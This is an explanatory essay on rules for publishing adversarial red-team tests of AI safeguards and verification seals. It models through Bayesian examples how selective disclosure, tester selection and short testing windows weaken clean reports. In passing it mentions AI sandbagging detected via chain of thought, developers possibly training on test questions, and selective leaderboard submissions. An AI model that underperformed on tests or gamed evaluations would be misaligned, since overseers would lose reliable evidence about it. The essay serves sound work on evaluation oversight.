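# Publication rules for adversarial tests of safety and verification systems, and the case for publishing negative results

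## What an adversarial test is and what a publication protocol settles

An adversarial test is a deliberate attempt by people, or programs working for them, to make a system fail. Practitioners call the people the red team. The name comes from American war games, in which a "blue team" played against an enemy "red team". Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which skilled intruders try to get into a network, and AI developers borrowed it from there, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the AI version as an organised search for "flaws and vulnerabilities", which testers frequently carry out in collaboration with the system's developers. This collaboration is hard to avoid, since only the developer can open the system to close inspection,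 but it is awkward because the party with the most to lose from a bad result helps to arrange the test.

A publication protocol is a set of rules that the parties agree on before testing starts. It covers what they will publish, who will publish it, when, and what they may withhold. It matters because most people who rely on an adversarial test were not present for it and see only a report or a sentence in a company's announcement, if anything.

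### The parties

The sponsor is the party whose system is under test and who commissions or at least permits the test. The tester carries it out, paid or unpaid. The outsiders who want to know how it went include the public, regulators, insurers and sometimes other governments.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic was the sponsor and METR the tester, and everyone else depends on what the two organisations published.

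A developer that gives testers access to a model before its release is the sponsor of the test, whether or not it pays them. For example, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous biological capabilities, asks some developers to cover its costs and takes no money from others, but both groups are sponsors. A researcher who attacks a public chatbot unasked has no sponsor and no contract that could prevent publication of the result.

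### A safeguard and a seal

The system under test may be a safety system, meaning a measure that should prevent harm. The best-known examples today are the safeguards that stop an AI model from helping with dangerous requests. NIST (2025) tried out its testing methods on a harmless version of this problem, using chatbots that had to answer questions about a television series without revealing plot twists the viewer had not reached. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. NIST asked its red teamers to break the guardrail, the rule on what the chatbot may and may not reveal, either by getting the chatbot to give away an ending or by getting it to withhold something innocent, such as which other shows the actors had been in. Because withholding innocent information counted as a failure, a chatbot could not pass by refusing every question.

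A verification system, by contrast, is equipment or a procedure that lets an outsider check whether a claim, such as a promise in a treaty, is true. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) close containers of nuclear material with a seal no larger than a coin. *Small device, big effect* (Wagman, 2022) describes the traditional model. The inspector runs a wire around the container, threads it through a metal base and snaps a cap on top. The cap and base have unique markings on their inner surfaces. On a later visit, perhaps years later, the inspector checks the wire and container for tampering, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters for examination. With a newer model, the inspector takes photographs on the spot and compares them with photographs from the day of installation. The seal lets inspectors find out afterwards that a container was opened while they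 were away, though it would not keep a determined person out.

In an adversarial test of this seal, a red team would receive a sealed container and try to open it, close it again and get it past an inspector. Replacing the seal with a good forgery would also count as success. The seal can also fail by looking broken when nobody has touched it, because an honest country then can't prove that it kept its word.

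The word "safeguard" causes confusion because it refers to a safety system in AI and a verification system in nuclear arms control. AI developers use it for a measure that keeps a model from doing harm. The IAEA uses "safeguards" for the activities by which it verifies that a country isn't using its nuclear programme to make weapons.

### What makes the test adversarial

A benchmark gives every system the same fixed list of questions in the same form, so the questions don't change in response to a system's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. An audit may include an adversarial test as one source of evidence. In a field trial, ordinary people use the system much as they would in daily life, without trying to break it.

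In an adversarial test, an opponent tries to make a system fail, so the result depends on the opponent as well as the system. A red team with one afternoon and no inside knowledge may fail to break a chatbot that a better team would break in a week. The test plan specifies what the red team will attack, who is on the team, what access they get, how long they have, and what counts as success.

CSET lists the last item, what it means to "break" a model, among the field's open questions. Suppose the spoiler chatbot never reveals an ending but remarks that a certain actor was free to take other work the following year. Some people would call that a spoiler and others wouldn't. Whoever writes the test plan decides, and so determines whether the conversation counts as a success for the red team or for the sponsor.

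### Two meanings of "negative result"

People who argue about publishing "negative results" often mean opposite things. Some mean adverse findings, which are bad news about the system, such as an attack that worked or a claim the inspector could not verify. Others mean null findings, such as an attack that did not work or a study that showed no effect. The phrase "negative finding" is safe to use only when it covers both.

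The same confusion exists in medicine. The HTA Glossary, a reference work for people who assess health technologies, defines a *negative study* as one without statistically significant findings, which suggests that the treatment probably does no good. The glossary notes that the term confuses people, because in a study of a drug's harms, "negative" means that no harm appeared.

Whether a sponsor welcomes a null finding depends on the question being tested. If a company runs a trial to find out whether its new drug works, a null finding hurts the company because the drug had no measurable effect. But the same company hopes for a null finding when it studies whether the drug damages the liver. An adversarial test resembles the liver study. If the red team tries for a month and fails to get through, the sponsor can publicize the result, but if the team gets through on the second day, the sponsor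 has a problem.

This is easy to overlook when applying a rule from medicine to AI. Drug companies are often accused of withholding trials in which the drug had no effect, but a sponsor of adversarial tests has no wish to withhold tests in which the attack failed.

### Who wants to hide what

A sponsor who learns that an attack worked has reasons to keep quiet, because customers may leave and regulators may start asking questions. Developers may well be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

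Suppressing a finished report is only one way to keep bad news from the public. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer who commissions reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when it expects good news, in which case unfavorable findings are never produced. They also discuss a contract with an exit clause, under which the developer may block the findings and the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. Findings that are published may be worded more weakly.

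Sponsors sometimes have good reasons to withhold results. Criminals can use a working method for getting past a safeguard until the sponsor fixes the flaw, and a detailed report may contain trade secrets. But outsiders cannot easily tell an honest delay from a cover-up. Brundage and colleagues complain that readers of AI companies' publications in general seldom have enough detail to tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

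Researchers have the opposite incentive, because someone whose reputation rests on breaking things gains much more from an adverse finding than from a null one. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, gives a logical reason for this as well as a social one. One working example proves the "existential" claim that an attack works, whereas the claim that a defence works is "universal". It has to hold for many models and for attackers who adapt, and a single later attack can overturn it. Zhang is writing about the low standing of papers on defence, but the reasoning seems to apply to failed attacks too. A researcher who reports a failed attack offers a small piece of evidence for a universal claim, and any reviewer will first ask whether the attack failed because the system was strong or because the researcher was weak.

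*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) describes incentives in the wider field of machine learning that push researchers towards positive results, and gatekeeping that keeps negative results out. One large conference has a workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", for unexpected negative results.

Testers who work under contract may enjoy breaking things as much as anyone, but if they depend on the sponsor for their next job, they have a reason to soften their findings, as Charnock and colleagues warn. They can therefore share the sponsor's temptation to play down problems, while freelance testers are tempted to exaggerate them.

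### The three rules

Three rules are meant to keep these temptations in check: someone other than the sponsor sets the test plan, the parties fix the publication terms before testing begins, and the results are published whatever the outcome. Lucid Computing commits to all three in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, but a sponsor can adopt one without the others.

Independent control of the test plan is meant to keep the sponsor from setting an easy test. A sponsor that writes the plan can leave out the component that worries its engineers, allow only two days, require an unreasonably complete break before anything counts as a success, or prepare for the attacks it knows are coming. The published report can then be accurate in every sentence, yet outsiders can learn very little from it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures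 and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked, and SecureBio reserves the right to choose its own methods. The sponsor still has some power over any plan that needs access to its building and computers, whoever wrote it.

The second rule, on timing, is meant to stop the parties from bargaining once they know the result. Before the test, a sponsor doesn't know whether it will have any reason to delay the report. Afterwards, it knows which findings it wants removed, and the tester, who may still be waiting for payment, is in a poor position to refuse. The rule also binds testers, who might otherwise decide not to write up a test that found nothing.

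A protocol has to answer at least these questions:

- How much will outsiders learn? Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels: nothing at all, a statement that the review took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with the evidence.
- Who writes the report and has the last word on its text?
- How long may the sponsor study a draft, and may it only correct errors of fact or also withhold approval?
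- What may the sponsor remove, and will the reader be able to see that something is missing?
- Can anyone stop publication altogether?
- May the tester tell the public which access the sponsor refused?

Agreeing on publication terms early doesn't make them good terms. An exit clause that both sides signed months before the test satisfies the timing rule, but the sponsor can still use it to bury every adverse finding. The protocol therefore needs a separate rule that results are released either way. This rule is meant to prevent selective publication, which is releasing some results and withholding others according to what they show. It binds both sides, so the sponsor can't withhold a successful attack and the tester can't discard a failed one.

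Publishing a test's result, whichever way it comes out, need not mean publishing every detail. A report can state that the red team got past the safeguard, how long it took and how serious the breach was, without including the wording the team used. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the sponsor may remove sensitive information, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that the tester tell readers whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

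The third rule is probably the easiest to promise in public, and without the first rule it carries almost no risk for a sponsor. A company that writes its own test plan can pledge to publish every result and keep that pledge without ever having an embarrassing result to publish.

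## How selective publication changes what a result is worth

A sponsor that hides its bad results makes the good results it publishes less valuable, even if they are all true. An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much.

Suppose half of all systems of a certain kind have a serious flaw. Suppose also that a red team finds the flaw in a flawed system with probability 0.7 and never reports a flaw in a sound one. The assumption of no false reports is plausible because a red team normally proves a flaw by demonstrating a working attack. A team that finds nothing writes a "clean" report.

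### One clean report from one team, or from four

Suppose there are 200 of these systems, 100 flawed and 100 sound. One team tests each system, and every sponsor has to publish the result. The teams find the flaw in 70 of the flawed systems and miss it in the other 30. Outsiders therefore see 130 clean reports, 100 about sound systems and 30 about flawed ones. Someone who reads a clean report should put the chance of a flaw at 30 in 130, or 23%, down from 50% before the test.

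Each sponsor might instead hire four independent teams and publish a single report, choosing a clean one if it can. A flawed system would then lack a clean report only if all four teams found the flaw, which happens with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The other 76 of the 100 flawed systems would get at least one clean report. Outsiders would see 176 clean reports, 76 of them about flawed systems, so a clean report would have a 43% chance of being about a flawed system. Readers would learn much less, even though the sponsors had paid for four times as much testing. A reader who thought the published test was the only one would still estimate the chance at 23%.

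A reader can learn far more if the sponsor has to release all four reports. A flawed system gets four clean reports with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, so four clean reports bring the chance of a flaw down to 0.8%. If even one team reports the flaw, the reader can be certain it exists.

In general, let p be the chance of a flaw before any test, d the chance that a team finds a flaw that exists, and n the number of teams. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a flaw in each case:

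- One clean report that the sponsor had to release: p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]
- One clean report that the sponsor picked from n: p(1 − dⁿ) / [p(1 − dⁿ) + (1 − p)]
- n clean reports, with every report released: p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

| Number of teams | Chance of a flaw after one clean report picked by the sponsor | Chance of a flaw after full release, all reports clean |
|---|---|---|
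| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 34% | 8% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 49% | less than 0.001% |

A sponsor with ten teams can get a clean report for almost any system, flawed or not, so the report is almost no evidence that the system is sound. Using better teams only partly solves this. If each team finds 90% of flaws and the sponsor picks one clean report from four, the chance that the system has a flaw is still 26%, compared with 9% for a single clean report that the sponsor had to release.

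The 43% depends on why the other three reports are missing. If the system were sound, all four reports would be clean, and a sponsor free to publish them all would have little reason to withhold three. An outsider who knew about the four teams could therefore conclude that the missing reports were bad. The example fits a sponsor whose readers don't know about the other teams, or one that always publishes a single report, perhaps because a product announcement has no room for more.

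In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has N pieces of data about his product, and the customer can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour, the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) build on this model in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They show that if the number of disclosed items stays fixed while the pool behind them grows, the disclosed items eventually carry no information. They also find that a law requiring senders to disclose a set number of items does little when the pool is large, because senders already disclose as many items as they can and choose the most favourable ones.

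A protocol that requires "at least one independent report" has the same weakness, and requiring two doesn't fix it. In the example, if the sponsor picks two clean reports out of four, the chance of a flaw is still 26%, slightly higher than after a single clean report that the sponsor couldn't withhold.

### Teams that miss the same things

The low figures for full release assume that the teams' failures are independent. Milgrom's result on the k best items also assumes independent data. But real red teams often learn from the same published attacks and use the same tools, and a sponsor may deny every team the same access.

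Suppose 20% of flaws lie where no team looks, for instance in a language that none of the testers speaks. Each team still finds 70% of all flaws, or 87.5% of those within reach. A flawed system then gets four clean reports with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴, or just over 0.2. The chance of a flaw after four clean reports is therefore 17% instead of 0.8%, and hiring a hundred more such teams would barely lower it. If b is the share of flaws outside every team's reach, the chance of a flaw can't fall below pb / [pb + (1 − p)], however many clean reports the sponsor publishes.

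If the teams' blind spots coincide completely, all four find the flaw or all four miss it, so four clean reports provide no more evidence than one. Selective publication then does no harm, because if one report is adverse, all four are, and the sponsor has no clean one to publish. In the intermediate case, where 20% of flaws can't be found by any team, one clean report picked from four leaves the chance of a flaw at 35%, compared with 43% for independent teams. A varied set of red teams is the best choice if every report is published, but it also gives a selective sponsor a better chance of getting a clean report on a flawed system.

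### When nothing appears

Outsiders often have no report to read. The sponsor may never have tested the system, or may have tested it, found a flaw and not published the result.

Let q be the probability that a test took place, and suppose that the sponsor publishes clean reports and hides adverse ones. With a sound system, outsiders hear nothing only if there was no test, which has probability 1 − q. With a flawed system, they hear nothing if there was no test or if the team found the flaw, which together have probability 1 − q + qd. When half of all systems have a flaw, the chance of a flaw given silence is

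(1 − q + qd) / [(1 − q + qd) + (1 − q)]

For any other starting chance p, p(1 − q + qd) replaces each 1 − q + qd, and (1 − p)(1 − q) replaces the final 1 − q.

If only one system in ten is tested, the lack of a published result raises the chance that a system is flawed from 50% to just 52%, because the system was probably never tested. The chance rises to 63% if half of systems are tested and 88% if nine in ten are. If a system was certainly tested and no result was published, the chance is 100%, because the sponsor would have published a clean report.

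### Why sponsors might publish of their own accord

The case of q = 1 is the basis of economists' well-known "unravelling" argument that sellers will disclose bad news even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the customer concludes that the box is empty.

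The argument also applies when safeguards withstood attack for anywhere from 0 to 100 hours. The sponsor whose safeguard lasted 100 hours publishes so that readers don't mistake it for a weaker one. Readers then know that any unpublished result is at most 99 hours, so the sponsor with 99 hours publishes for the same reason. This continues down through 98 hours and below, until only the sponsor with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

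Milgrom reaches the same conclusion with a model of a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport them. When there is no limit on how much information the buyer can take in, the buyer assumes in every equilibrium that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by concealing nothing that matters to the purchase. Grossman asked what a law compelling disclosure would add to a law against lying. By this argument it would add nothing, and a rule on releasing adverse findings would be unnecessary too.

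But the argument depends on several conditions that adversarial tests often fail to meet. Readers must be able to check what the sponsor tells them with little or no effort or expense. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, to use another of Grossman's examples, but a patient can't easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A clean red-team report is more like the doctor's claim, because few outsiders can repeat the attack.

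Grossman's remedy for claims of this sort is a warranty against a later event that is easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Customers then become suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. A sponsor could in principle promise compensation if someone breaks its safeguard, but the victims of a serious failure may not be its customers, and they may not find out which system failed.

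Full disclosure also depends on disclosure having no cost. In work from the early 1980s by Jovanovic and Verrecchia, summarised in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), a cost of disclosure leads everyone below some threshold of quality to keep quiet. For a sponsor, the cost may be revealing a trade secret or giving attackers a hint. The 2026 paper adds a model in which the private information is the age of an observation. If certifying that age has any cost, holders of fresh observations certify it and holders of stale ones stay silent. Something similar may happen with tests of AI models, since results can go stale as developers keep changing the models.

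Above all, readers must know that the sponsor has a result. Grossman says explicitly that his customers know that the seller knows the number of apples. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that N, the number of pieces of data, could instead be random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea.

### Dye's objection

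Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. A cost to the business can't explain their silence. In Dye's model, as Jiang (2019) describes it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, one explanation is that the manager may have no evidence. A manager who has evidence can disclose it or pretend to have none, and one without evidence can't prove the lack of it. The chain of reasoning about apples then fails, because silence has more than one possible explanation.

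A sponsor can gain by hiding a low score when outsiders don't know whether a test took place. Suppose the test in the red-team example gives a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of attacks that the safeguard stops, and every score is equally likely. The sponsor wants outsiders to expect as high a score as possible. If outsiders believe there was an even chance of a test, the sponsor will publish any score above about 41 and hide the rest. Outsiders who hear nothing should put the chance that there was no test at about 71%, and in that case the expected score is 50. There is a 29% chance that the sponsor is hiding a score, and hidden scores average about 21. The overall expected score is therefore about 41, so a sponsor with a score of 35 does better by keeping quiet.

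The cut-off for this example is 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). It falls to 24 when outsiders are 90% sure that a test took place and to 9 when they are 99% sure. It reaches zero only when they are completely certain, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result. A small doubt about whether the test happened is enough to keep the worst scores, which outsiders most need to see, from being published.

Doubt about what a test found has the same effect as doubt about whether it took place. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller reports the result if it shows high quality and says nothing if it shows low quality, and the buyer can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. A sponsor can hide a bad red-team result in the same way, because red teams sometimes run out of time or lose access halfway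 through.

Jiang's own model deals with records of unknown length. New hedge funds trade with their owners' money for a while before they admit outside investors, who don't know when this trading began. The manager can't leave out single bad weeks, but he can start the published record after a run of losses. Investors can never rule out that the full record is longer than the one he shows. Managers in this model sometimes include early losses that they could have cut, but those with bad records still pass for managers with short ones. Similarly, when an AI developer's published list of red-team exercises begins with a successful one, readers can't tell whether earlier exercises were left out.

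### Announcing a test in advance

A sponsor can announce a test before it starts, so that outsiders know it took place. This raises q to 1, or close to it. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models investors who find out with some probability whether a firm has received information. As this probability rises, the firm becomes willing to disclose worse news. Clinical trial registries put advance announcement into practice.

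The announcement needs a date by which the result will appear, because without one the sponsor can always say the work isn't finished. It also has to give the sponsor few ways to avoid publishing. If sponsors call off one announced test in ten for innocent reasons and say nothing further, q drops to 0.9, and the chance of a flaw given silence drops from 100% to 88%. Requiring sponsors to explain cancellations publicly makes it somewhat harder to hide a flaw this way. Some sponsors may respond by not testing at all, an objection critics also raise to compulsory release.

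When a sponsor announces a test, readers still don't know how many unannounced tests it ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models this problem. A sender runs one public experiment, whose result everyone sees, and can then run more in private and reveal whichever results it likes. Only the sender knows how many more it can run. In the paper's example, the receiver takes action 0 if the chance that things are good is below one third, action 2 if it is between one third and two thirds, and action 3 if it is above two thirds. The sender wants the receiver to take the highest-numbered action.

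Suppose the public experiment leaves the chance at one half, and the receiver is ready to take action 2. The sender can investigate in secret and, if the answer is good, reveal it to move the receiver to action 3. If the answer is bad, the sender can say nothing and still get action 2. A receiver who suspects this will trust the sender less, which hurts honest senders too. But if the public experiment has already raised the chance to three quarters, the receiver will take action 3 anyway, and the sender gains nothing from secret tests. This gives sponsors a reason to make the announced test hard, since a clean result from a weak test leaves readers wondering about tests they haven't seen.

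Dai and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments. The sender can then run that many, even if some are pointless, and publish them all to prove that it has hidden nothing. A maximum is much easier to establish for a seal, where someone can count the specimens that leave the store, than for an AI model that the developer's own staff can attack at any time.

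### How people read silence

All of this assumes that readers draw the right conclusion when a sponsor says nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. If unravelling held, nearly all senders would disclose. Instead, they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

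The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed. The more a sender withheld, the more trusting that sender expected receivers to be, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, so the senders who kept quiet had judged them correctly and benefited from it.

In the red-team example, readers should put the chance of a flaw at 100% when a test was announced but no report followed. If half of them do so and the other half trust the sponsor and stay at 50%, the average estimate is 75%. Publishing the adverse finding would raise the average to 100%, so the sponsor does better to say nothing, even if only a few readers are trusting.

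Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who learn after every round what the sender was hiding can adjust. Readers of AI companies' announcements seldom learn what was withheld, so they have less chance to correct their trust. The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Farina and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards in which businesses concealed more than the theory predicts.

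Their own experiment compares concealing unfavourable evidence with picking favourable evidence. Senders saw a pool of signals about a hidden state and could show the receiver some of them, up to a limit of one or three. The pool was either no larger than that limit or contained 10 or 50 signals, and everyone knew its size. Senders often concealed bad signals when the pool was small, but when it was large they seldom concealed anything and showed their best signals instead. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not sceptical enough. Their mistakes were about as large for picked evidence as for concealed evidence, but picking did more damage overall because it was far more common. Outsiders who read a red-team report rarely know how large a pool its results came from, so their task is harder than the receivers' was.

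In the experiment, a minority of senders showed their best signals when the state was good but withheld them when it was bad and they would have misled the receiver. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Some sponsors may behave this way, but a publication protocol can hardly rely on it.

Readers may also be too trusting of a report that covers only some of the dangers. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, let senders disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected that revealing only one attribute would make receivers more suspicious, so they disclosed more bad news. The receivers did not become more suspicious. A developer that publishes a red team's findings on biological weapons but leaves out those on hacking may therefore arouse less suspicion than it expects.

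An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For an adversarial test, the simplest way to do this is to publish a notice, on the promised date, that the test took place and that the sponsor has not released the result. Readers who see the notice don't have to spot the missing report themselves or work out what its absence means.

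## Who chooses the testers and writes the test plan

A sponsor can weaken a test in many ways. It can pick friendly testers, narrow the scope, supply an unrepresentative version of the system, restrict access, allow too little time, set a high bar for what counts as a successful attack, see the plan in advance, or repeat the test until the system passes. Some of this happens because people are in a hurry, so an outsider who spots a weak test plan can't easily tell whether anyone intended it.

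### Choosing and paying the testers

Outside testing of an unreleased AI model starts with an invitation from the developer. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The contracts are usually one-off and confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes don't disclose who the assessors were.

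OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues also want payment to be independent of results, but they don't think this is enough while auditors hope to get their next contract from the same company.

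They therefore go further and ask that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that audit firms not also sell it consulting. People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period. No single client should provide a large part of an auditor's income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees, but the paper concedes that AI may need a higher one because there are so few leading developers to audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Someone other than the audited company should pay for audits that aim at high assurance, though the paper leaves open who and calls for urgent research.

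The testing of GPT-5 shows why ownership matters. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, more than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI red team spent several weeks attacking it. miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's team may have been as tough as any other, but a rule against testers having a financial stake in the developer would stop it from leading an audit.

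### Scope, version and access

A narrow scope can keep testers away from the weakest part of a system, or keep them from testing at all. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the main safety question was whether a malicious person could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI tested this itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response to their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting some of them. OpenAI said it asked outsiders for a review rather than a separate test because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That is plausible, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch problems that emerge only when someone runs the test.

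Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors widen the scope of an audit as they go, since an important problem may become visible only halfway through. The final report should list whatever the auditors left out, along with the reason, whether that was money, relevance or a refusal by the company.

Testers may also receive a different version from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a copy saved during development), and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version may have better safeguards than the one they tested, or new weaknesses. Auditors should therefore check that the system they tested, including its settings, matches the one in use, and their conclusions should lapse when the developer makes a material change.

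Access strongly affects what a red team can find. Google gave outside groups "black-box" access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, so they could send it requests and read the answers but not examine its internal workings. For GPT-5, OpenAI let some testers use versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That reasoning can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

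By default, OpenAI gives testers models intended for public release, with deeper access when it decides an evaluation needs it. It also sets the security conditions for sensitive access, which probably gives it a practical veto over individual testers as well as over what they may see. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do when a client withholds records. The refusal would then count against the company even if nobody could overrule it.

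### Time before a release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Testers usually seem to get less, according to a list of published testing times that Miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and spot-checked.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
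|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

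GPT-5 comes closest to the standard, because METR received its first copy four weeks before the release. Some earlier models had more time, such as GPT-4, for which OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch. The list covers only cases with a published duration, so the typical figure could be higher or lower.

Shortening a test can make a clean report much less informative. Suppose again that half of all systems have a serious flaw, and that a red team would find 70% of these flaws in 20 working days, with the same chance of success each day. A clean report after 20 days leaves a 23% chance of a flaw, and one after 15 days leaves 29%. After three days the team would have found only about 17% of the flaws, so a clean report would lower the chance only from 50% to 45%. These figures overstate the value of a short test, because a real team spends some of its first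 days setting up.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time before the release. It received a first copy of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, for a launch on 5 February, and it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. If Anthropic had left it out, readers might never have known that a tester had looked at the model and decided it didn't have enough time to reach a verdict.

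The simplest safeguard is a minimum testing period that starts when the testers have a working copy of the model. The developer can still release the model before the period ends, but it must then say that the test was incomplete.

### The pass mark, the preview and the retest

Whoever defines success can make it almost unreachable for the red team. The gpt-oss experiment tested whether retraining could bring the model to "High" capability, a threshold from OpenAI's own safety policy. An outsider could agree with every measurement and still think the threshold too high. Someone other than the sponsor should therefore write down the criterion before the test. The report should also give results below the threshold, so that readers can tell a near miss from total failure.

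Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company exploiting advance knowledge of a test. Regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed and public driving routine. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the routine and turned up the pollution controls during the test. In 2015 it became public that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed.

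An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on the test questions, perhaps without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions and the model's answers without permission. OpenAI says it gives some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it stores neither. Testers can also plant marker text among their questions and later check whether a new model recognises it. A stronger measure is a secure computing environment that the developer can't observe. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Lucid Computing wants to go further and keep the test plan from the system's builder.

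Fixing a flaw and testing again is good practice, and a sponsor that does so should be able to publish the better result. But a sponsor could also fix nothing and keep hiring new teams until one misses the flaw. If each team misses it 30% of the time, the sponsor will get a clean report after a little more than three attempts on average. Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants there before it released Llama 4, and that the site allowed developers to publish only the scores they liked. A leaderboard isn't an adversarial test, but publishing only the best of several attempts makes either result misleading. A rule against this would require sponsors to number every attempt and publish the whole series, with a description of what changed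 between tests.

### The Pentagon's testing office

For more than 40 years, the United States has had an office whose job is to take most of these decisions away from the people who want a weapon to pass. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), the testing office grew out of concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The testing office oversees operational testing, which means trying out equipment in the field under realistic combat conditions. This is broader than red-teaming because it also covers things like whether ordinary soldiers can use the equipment, but it includes a form of red-teaming because a realistic combat test has to include an enemy.

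The president nominates the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can speak directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval. The president may dismiss the director but has to tell Congress why.

The armed services run the tests, but they can't begin testing a major weapons programme until the director has approved the plan and its budget in writing. The director also decides how many missiles or vehicles the testers will get. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in roles they would have in a real war, such as maintenance, and a contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. Tests that consist entirely of computer modelling don't count.

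The director then reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress has to receive the same report as the secretary, who can attach comments but can't change the text. The department can't decide on full production until Congress has the report.

A weapons programme pays for its own test, but it can't take its money to a more lenient director or approve a cheaper plan. These limits distinguish it from the arrangement that worries critics of AI auditing, though in both the party under test pays. Who chooses the tester and sets the budget seems to matter more than who pays.

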